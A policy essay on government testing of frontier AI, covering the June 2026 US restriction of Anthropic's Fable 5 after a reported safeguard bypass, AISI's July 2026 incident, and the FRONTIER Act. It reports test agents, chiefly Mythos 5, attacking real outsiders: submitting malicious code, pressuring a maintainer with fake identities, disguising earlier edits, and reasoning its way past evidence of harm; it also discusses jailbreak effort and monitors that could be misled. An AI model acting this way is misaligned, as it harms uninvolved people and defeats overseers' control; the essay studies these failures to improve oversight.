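The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic have taken months. In June 2026, officials in Washington took about a day to act on a technical claim about a new Anthropic model, and the company withdrew the model worldwide.

Anthropic had released the model in two versions on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version, after Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. People still disagree about whether the failure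 was serious enough to justify the order.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day, but added that he was worried about the hacking ability of every company's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

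At 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic argued that the bypass was relatively simple and that other models could produce the same results. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring government approval before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use the models. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it had blocked access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

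The government has not published the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so the public account comes largely from Anthropic and unnamed officials. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter did not specify the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow failure, but agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

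The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the flaw, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused (*They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release, but officials say the company failed to honour Trump's new executive order on AI security.

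The bypass may not have been the main reason for the order. Semafor's sources linked the order to suspected Chinese access to Mythos, though an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised this with the company (Fortune, 2026). The Washington Post, whose reporting Herrera and Nolan summarise, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos beyond those on a list the officials had approved. If this explains the order, a careful check of Amazon's report might not have prevented it.

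Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. Anthropic then worked with the government on an improved filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also wrongly blocks ordinary programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it lifted the controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review. Fable 5 returned the next day. Sexton notes that the administration did not explain what had made the model safe.

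### Who had tested the model

Anthropic says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests. But AISI did get past the safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer agent tasks, according to Anthropic's own documentation for the model, cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the American think tank CNAS. Anthropic presumably did not count this as universal. Anyone in Washington who had read the documentation would have known that skilled testers could get past the safeguards, so Amazon's news should not have been a great surprise.

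According to Sexton, the officials who received Amazon's warning had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations, and the order did not result from a systematic evaluation. It is not publicly known whether any of them asked CAISI to check the report before acting. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but did not say when the tests took place.

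The date of CAISI's tests matters because CAISI is part of the department that issued the order. If CAISI tested the old safeguards before the launch, Lutnick's staff could have put Amazon's finding in context that afternoon, and either nobody asked them or their advice did not prevail. If CAISI tested them only after 12 June, the department restricted the model before checking its safeguards. A lack of published results would not show when CAISI tested them, since officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

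### What to ask about a reported failure

An experienced tester who received Amazon's report would first try to reproduce the failure on the version the public used. Models can answer the same request differently each time, so this would take several attempts. The tester would then find out how widely the technique worked, how much skill it took and whether it produced anything dangerous. They would also try the same tasks on other models. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA set up a permanent process for doing this.

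| Question | How a tester could answer it | What is public about Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Can others reproduce it? | Repeat it many times on the released model | Anthropic accepts that it released something the safeguards normally block |
| How general is it? | Try it on unrelated requests and on longer tasks | Anthropic calls it narrow |
| How much effort does it take? | Record the time and expertise needed | Anthropic told officials it was relatively simple |
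| What dangerous help does it release? | Ask security specialists to judge the output | Several software flaws, and code showing how to exploit one of them |
| Do similar models fail too? | Give them the same tasks | Every model Anthropic tried, at least eight, could produce the same code |

Most of these answers come from Anthropic, which had good reason to want the finding to look minor. It did show the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that AI models need to be able to help defenders in this way.

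Anthropic's claim that the bypass was simple is reassuring only if the results were harmless, because more people can use a simple technique. The comparison with weaker models suggests that the results were harmless, at least in Amazon's examples, but it cannot show what else the technique might have released. To find out, a tester would have to try the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 could do and see whether Fable 5 then did them too. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, and a government team with access to both versions could have checked that claim.

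After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such failures from 0 to 4. It is working on the scale with its Glasswing partners. The rating depends on what an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can find it. If the attacker gains nothing beyond what existing tools already provide, the rating is 0 regardless of the other factors.

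Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the failure would have been rated severe. The same bypass would be rated zero today, because every security scanner detects that flaw. An official therefore has to know what other tools can do at the time of the report, and that knowledge soon goes out of date.

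On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would presumably rate zero or close to it on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic drafted that scale after the order, however, so it would be better if someone with no model to defend decided how much each factor counts.

### Why one failure says little

AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a government that asks only whether someone can get past a model's safeguards will get the same answer for all of them. But the effort required varies widely. For certain kinds of dangerous request, AISI's experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they did for another model released six months earlier.

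In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) reports that the time needed to break a model's safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The time also varied by subject, from 5 hours for biological misuse to 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will be better protected. Davies attributes the improvements to engineering work on the safeguards.

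Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how little a bare report of failure adds. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model's safeguards are dangerously weak. If they are weak, the chance that somebody reports a failure in the first week is 99%. If they are strong, it is still 95%, because every model fails somewhere. Once a report arrives, the probability that the safeguards are weak is

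(0.20 × 0.99) / (0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21,

which is almost what it was before. Now suppose that testers find a universal jailbreak within an hour, which would happen with half of weakly protected models but only 5% of strongly protected ones. The probability rises to

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 0.71.

The figures are invented, but they show why officials should want to know about generality and effort before they act.

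In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. That was a more general failure than the one Amazon is known to have reported, yet the government did not restrict GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness, as developers often do when testers find one. But an administration official told Axios that the government treated the models differently because no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

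That reason is sensible in principle, since a bypass is more dangerous on a more capable model. But GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Unless Mythos 5 was much more capable than the preview, the difference in danger was probably smaller than the difference in treatment.

There is also a case for the order. Anthropic itself had decided that the version with fewer safeguards was too dangerous for general release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that, if users could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, the national security risk might have been large enough to justify intervention. The warning was more credible because it came from a company that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. A suspension can also be reversed, unlike an attack. A pause of two or three days while CAISI checked the report would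 have been easy to defend, but the controls lasted 18 days.

### What the US had in place

The United States had an organisation, CAISI, that could have done the checking. It had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and let experts from across government take part.

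Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, similar to the versions AISI requests. To judge a report like Amazon's, CAISI would also need the version on sale, with its safeguards in place.

NIST's announcement also described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Five weeks later, White House officials directed Jassy to the Treasury. The Treasury was a natural choice because Bessent was already leading the response to Mythos, given the threat that cyberattacks posed to banks. But he would have needed CAISI, or somebody with similar skills, to judge what Jassy said.

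Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June had given CAISI a smaller role than the May announcement suggested. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only consulted. Early access for the government remains voluntary.

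Administration officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of this order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic released the model a week into the 60 days. Officials finished the voluntary framework around the deadline, at the beginning of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In June, Anthropic could have cooperated informally, as it says it did, but it could not have followed a finished procedure.

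Officials could not have judged Amazon's report with the benchmark, even if it had been finished. Under the executive order, the benchmark measures what models can do, but the question in June was how well Fable 5's safeguards kept people from using those abilities.

The executive order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used separate export powers to make Anthropic ask permission before supplying foreign users. One person familiar with the matter described this to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the department's letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not design those export powers for publicly accessible AI systems.

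### Testers whom nobody has to consult

The episode supports part of the case for government evaluators. Without a technical check, officials had to choose between Amazon's account and Anthropic's, and a government in that position can overreact as easily as underreact. The reported demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass suggests that some officials did not know how every other model's safeguards had fared, although AISI's published report would have told them.

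Speed is a better reason for regulators to employ their own testers. A team that already has the model, the equipment and the security clearances can start work within an hour of a call like Jassy's. A private evaluator could do this under a standing contract, but Amazon might hesitate to share a dangerous finding with a firm that also works for its competitors.

Yet the department that restricted Fable 5 employed its own testers. Hiring more would not have helped if Lutnick and Bessent did not consult them, just as CARB's laboratory did not help when the agency approved Audi's engines on the company's word. Congress could require a written assessment from CAISI before the government restricts a model on technical grounds. In an emergency, the government could restrict the model first, but the restriction would lapse after a few days unless CAISI had submitted its assessment. Ministers and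 presidents could still overrule the testers, but they would have to do so knowingly. If the real reason for the order was distrust of Anthropic, an assessment would also have made it harder to present the decision as technical.

The executive order raises a different problem because the NSA both helps set the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists would leave the final decision to the government but use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of Anthropic than of the NSA.

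The NSA also has its own interests in the matter. It was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks, according to a Financial Times story cited by the Center for AI Safety, and it had reportedly pushed for the export controls before Fable 5's release. An agency that uses a model for attacks has a reason to keep it from others, whether or not the model's safeguards work. But the NSA probably knows more about how attackers operate than any other American agency, and a benchmark written without it would be worse. The government could let the NSA help set the standard and have CAISI test models against it. If the two agencies disagreed about a model, the White House would at least know before acting that the evidence was uncertain.

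## AISI's July 2026 incident: when government testing goes wrong

On 28 July 2026, four weeks after the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, AISI's staff discovered that AI agents they were testing had been attacking real people and organisations on the internet without being told to. AISI calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, and much of the case for government testing rests on its record. If its staff could lose control of a test, a newer institute's staff presumably could too.

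### What the agents did

AISI was comparing one of its existing cyber ranges with a new one. It ran seven models on the two simulated networks a total of 122 times, and in each run an agent had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 took such actions.

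| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave from a fresh start. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The 44 clean runs also don't show that the other five models never misbehave. If those models misbehaved in 6% of runs, all 44 runs would still be clean in about one in 15 such exercises.

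In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, reaching a target by tampering with software that others rely on. It submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI tools to run harmful code. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the effort lasted 34 hours.

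The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, though it says a few actions had limited effects. It also admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. Ten runs without harm are weak evidence of safety. If each had an independent 25% chance of hurting somebody, all ten would still end harmlessly about 6% of the time.

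On the morning of 28 July, AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. But the agents had begun acting outside their task on 25 July. For up to three days, nobody at AISI knew that its experiment involved members of the public, who had not agreed to take part.

### A judgement about risk that nobody had updated

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters, as usual in its cyber tests. Both choices were common practice in the field. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, the closed-off environment that separated them from AISI's other systems.

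Faulty instructions made matters worse by leading the agent, in a number of runs, to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. AISI had no monitoring built to follow this test as it ran, and the alert came from its general security monitoring after detecting unusual data leaving the system.

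AISI admitted that it had judged the risk of the open connection acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had plenty of reasons to do so. In March 2026 it released a benchmark that tests whether agents can escape from sandboxes (AISI). In April it reported that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated corporate network. On 21 July it published its study of cheating in cyber tests, and on the same day OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked outside services. AISI's agents began attacking outside services four days later.

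Four days is enough time to close an internet connection, though not to rebuild a laboratory. AISI's staff must also have known about the cheating before they published. Perhaps they had prepared for the wrong failure, since an agent given internet access doesn't need to escape.

This weakens the claim that people who run tests stay up to date. AISI's staff knew better than almost anyone how fast models were improving, yet they kept an old assumption about their own equipment. AISI had calculated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which amounts to almost sixfold growth in a year. An annual review of risk would therefore be far too slow, and even a quarterly one would have to allow for growth of more than 50% between reviews. Reviewing the risk whenever a more capable model arrives would make more sense than reviewing it on a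 fixed schedule.

### Why instructions were not enough

A simple remedy would be to tell agents which targets are off limits. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that would have helped. The researchers, all from AISI, used simulated websites to recreate the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. A model on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, so the researchers could edit the summary and see what the model did next.

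They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with its task without being asked, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack cut this to 3 samples out of 25, which is a large improvement for one instruction but still a 12% failure rate on a direct prohibition. An instruction in the original prompt might have worked better.

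The model often concluded from weak evidence that its target was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file for AI coding tools that the project's maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers use such tools. Its bad arguments always favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but they had no access to Anthropic's training process, so they could offer only indirect evidence of the cause.

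In a separate incident at Anthropic, a monitor that reviewed Mythos 5's work would probably have missed the attack, because the model's reasoning made it sound legitimate. A monitor of outgoing network traffic, the kind that caught the agents at AISI, is harder to mislead this way.

### The objection to in-house evaluation

To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to remove some of its safeguards. They then give it tools and a difficult goal. A government that does this creates a hazard in its own laboratory, and the better its staff are at drawing out the model's abilities, the more capable the agent they have to contain. If containment fails, the public is worse off than if the government had never run the test.

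The staff also accumulate things that others would like to steal, including access to unreleased models, methods for getting past safeguards and records of which attacks worked. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to public models in March and ran up substantial charges, then probed its systems in May and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security. A state laboratory with classified information about weapons would be a more attractive target. After its OpenClaw experiment in April, AISI also warned that an agent could leak sensitive details in its requests to outside services.

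Security takes time as well as money. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and could resume most of its work only around the beginning of October, about nine weeks later. Several of its teams worked on the repairs, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Models' time horizons grow by between a third and a half in nine weeks, at the doubling times AISI and METR have measured. AISI also had to search old test transcripts for incidents it had missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* puts the number of messages in them at close to four million. A person who read one every ten seconds would need more than five years of full-time work, so software has to do most of the searching.

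The incident also raises the question of who checks AISI, which is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI discovered the incident, investigated it, judged how serious it was and decided what to publish. Ministers and Parliament can ask questions, but they would struggle to judge the answers, just as they struggle to judge a developer's report. Most people with the skills to do so work for AISI, for the developers whose models misbehaved, or for METR, which has close ties to AISI.

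### Developers had the same problem

Leaving the tests to developers would not have kept the public safe that summer. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the OpenAI escape the EU's AI Office is asking about compromised four outside services in all. The agents had bypassed the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. Anthropic, which had disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, later found a fourth.

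Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner built the tests behind all four of its cases. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. So private contractors can make this kind of mistake too, although by the end of August METR had found no sign that agents in its own tests had hacked anyone.

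The comparison does not entirely excuse AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents offline, whereas AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet. Government tests also usually add to developers' tests instead of replacing them, so each institute that runs unfiltered models creates another place where containment can fail. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count organisations like AISI in ten other countries. Public testing therefore has to prevent enough harm to make up for the risk it adds.

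AISI says this was the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover in a controlled evaluation. That description is generous, because an evaluation that reaches strangers is not well controlled. Its researchers later learned much more without involving outsiders. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. Few organisations would have had both the access and the motive to compare two rival developers' models in this way, which counts in AISI's favour.

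AISI also deserves some credit for its openness. It published its report a week after the alert, including the unflattering parts. Before that, it had told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the affected users. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents too, so such openness is not unique to public bodies. But AISI had less commercial reason to play the matter down. It also took some risk by admitting that it had lost control of two models, because it depends on developers' goodwill for access.

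### What had changed by the end of November

In August, AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can stop a test while it runs, and a review of how it designs tests. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes. It called this the first phase and was resuming most, but not all, of its testing. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. OpenAI also tightened its practice and announced the change in October, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

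However, AISI can't fix the models. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in the simulated scenarios, but they were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had just become better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 and two other models mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account, which suggests that more capable versions might persist.

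Safer tests may also be less informative. In 89% of its simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It attacked outsiders in almost a third of runs, but nobody can be sure it would act the same way on the real internet. Testers can recover some realism by letting agents download from a short list of real websites but not post anything, though an agent could still detect that such a network was unusual.

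AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was sharing transcripts and access with METR for the review. As of 25 November, nearly four months after the incident, AISI's list of publications did not include it. Anthropic has published its own analysis, but like AISI's, it concentrates on why the model misbehaved. To explain why AISI left the connection open, METR would need to see AISI's risk assessments and interview the people who approved them.

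A review can be useful before it is finished. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It found that set only while collecting material for METR's review. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, of which software flagged 9.2 million for closer inspection, and found nothing else as serious.

### How good a public tester has to be

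AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is the right starting point because staff then don't have to predict what a new model will do. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November, similarly warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting an agent's permissions, rehearsing an emergency shutdown, and working out beforehand how the agent could misuse its tools.

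No barrier is perfect, so a tester needs several. Suppose network controls stop 95% of attempts to reach outsiders, and a live monitor stops 80% of the rest. Then 1% get through:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01.

If agents make an attempt in 8% of runs, as they did in July, an exercise of 122 runs has about a 10% chance of letting at least one through. If they make one in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did in the simulated scenarios, the chance is about 52%. Barriers that are adequate for one model can therefore be far too weak for another. The calculation assumes that the two barriers fail independently, so the true risk would be much higher if a single misconfiguration could disable both.

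| What a public tester must be able to do | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Contain an agent that is trying to reach outsiders | Hire specialists to attack the test environment from inside |
| Notice and stop a bad run within minutes | Stage one without warning the staff on duty |
| Give agents tasks they can solve within the rules | Ask for a worked solution to each task |
| Reassess the risk before testing a more capable model | Compare the dates of assessments with the dates of tests |
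| Accept an investigation it does not control | See whether the investigator can interview staff and publish freely |

In July AISI failed the second, third and fourth of these requirements, and it had not attempted the first for the open internet. AISI says it has since dealt with much of this, but no outside body has yet publicly confirmed it. Someone other than AISI has to act to meet the last requirement. Britain already has a model for this in aviation, where the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes separately from the regulator.

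A ministry that cannot meet this standard can still do a lot of testing. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and question sets or expert conversations with a model don't need an open connection. The objection applies mainly to tests of capable agents with their safeguards removed. A new institute would do better to leave those tests to a laboratory that has passed an outside inspection, and to send its own staff there to learn.

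## The FRONTIER Act: would licensed private verifiers be enough?

A government that doubts its own ability to contain dangerous tests could have private firms run them. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would have the Commerce Department license private firms to check the biggest AI developers. This is the strongest rival to in-house evaluation because its supporters can accept most of the premises of the argument for testing in-house, including that developers should not judge themselves, that outsiders need deep access and that tests go out of date.

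The bill has three sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and OpenAI has endorsed its requirement for independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). In September, it was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

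An earlier draft from June combined private verifiers with a permanent public tester. CAISI would have licensed the verifiers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the draft would have established CAISI by law, with a director overseeing evaluations. The July bill instead has a new official license the verifiers and does not mention CAISI.

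### What the verifiers would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require some frontier developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to continuously assess their safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. The verifier would also cover models used only internally. This requirement would apply to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI and took in more than $50 million in revenue would need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own published framework, and the auditor would not need a licence.

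An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would license the verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep its methods current. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if technology made the verifier's methods obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the second case, a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and that the developer had failed to fix it, which would give verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

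The bill says developers "retain" verifiers, so the developer would choose the firm and presumably pay it. The bill explicitly allows payment for the annual audit as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The bill has no such clause for licensed verifiers and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations.

The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers demand unredacted records and staff interviews, and it would let the government see the verifiers' full reports. METR had neither guarantee when it studied Anthropic's records. The bill also sets deadlines.

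| Event | What must follow |
|---|---|
| Regular assessment | A report at least every six months, sent to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| Developer receives the report | A written reply within 14 days, then the verifier's opinion of it within 7 |
| Verifier decides an earlier favourable finding no longer holds | A supplementary report within 7 days |
| Verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Referral to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours |
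| Secretary issues a provisional order | It lapses after 45 days at most |
| Secretary issues a final order | It lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding |

An emergency order could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could issue one before hearing from the developer if the danger were urgent enough. The developer could then ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. An emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to use this procedure to repeat the Fable 5 order on those grounds.

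A "catastrophic risk" is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Verifiers would not have to show that this risk is small. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $10 billion a year and might cause a disaster costing $100 billion. The benefits are greater as long as the yearly chance of disaster is below

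10 / 100 = 10%.

A verifier who put the chance at 5% would pass the model and one who put it at 15% would fail it, but existing tests can't tell those two probabilities apart. Even if they could, someone would have to decide how much danger the public should accept for the benefits. An elected government has a better claim to make that decision than a firm the developer hired.

The system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first suitable firm got its licence. The requirement would therefore take effect after about 18 months at the earliest. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, models' time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time. A public laboratory could start sooner, but only because CAISI already exists.

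### The case for private firms

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and dozens of others, argues that private firms should do most of the auditing under public oversight. Governments struggle to hire and keep experts, and private firms can pay them much more. The AI Office's advertised salaries, for example, are a small fraction of what top AI companies pay. Developers can also afford the fees. The paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, one with deeper access $1 million or more, and continuous auditing several million a year. Even $5 million a year is well under 1% of the $10 billion that a developer must have spent before the bill requires a verifier.

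Private firms can also move faster. A firm that needs a virologist next month can hire or subcontract one, while the AI Office took about 20 months to appoint its scientific adviser. The paper describes a lead auditor who brings together AI evaluators, security testers, lawyers and accountants, and takes responsibility for the result. Few public bodies could keep all these specialists busy. An auditor with several clients could also compare their safety practices and spread the better ones.

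The political argument for private verifiers is that no single institution should control the oversight of AI. A government may want to use a model for its own purposes, protect a national champion or punish a company it dislikes. Pressuring several competing firms is harder than giving an order to one agency. The bill would provide only part of this protection, because a political appointee could revoke the licence a verifier's business depends on.

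These are good arguments, and the one about pay is especially hard to answer. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would gain from a market in audits, but they want governments to set minimum standards, supervise auditors and punish negligence. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. Governments would approve its standards, but it could pay its staff more than governments do.

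### The trouble with being paid by the client

Enron's auditor missed or overlooked enormous problems at a company that paid it large fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that banning payment for favourable results would not be enough, because an auditor could still want to please a client in the hope of being rehired. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. If only six developers were large enough to need verifiers, even a firm that served all six and was paid equally by each would get 17% of its fees from each one. The firm could take other work, but consulting for developers would create new conflicts of interest.

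A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for a random group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common fund, and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories reduced their pollution.

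Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so the effect might be smaller for AI. But the experiment shows that private testing can improve a great deal when companies no longer choose their testers. The FRONTIER Act would leave that choice with the developer. Congress could fix this without building a laboratory, by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers.

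The Gujarat auditors also knew that someone might repeat their work. Suppose six developers each receive two reports a year, and verifiers wrongly pass two of the twelve. If the government rechecks three reports at random, the chance that it picks at least one of the bad ones is

1 − (10/12 × 9/11 × 8/10) ≈ 45%.

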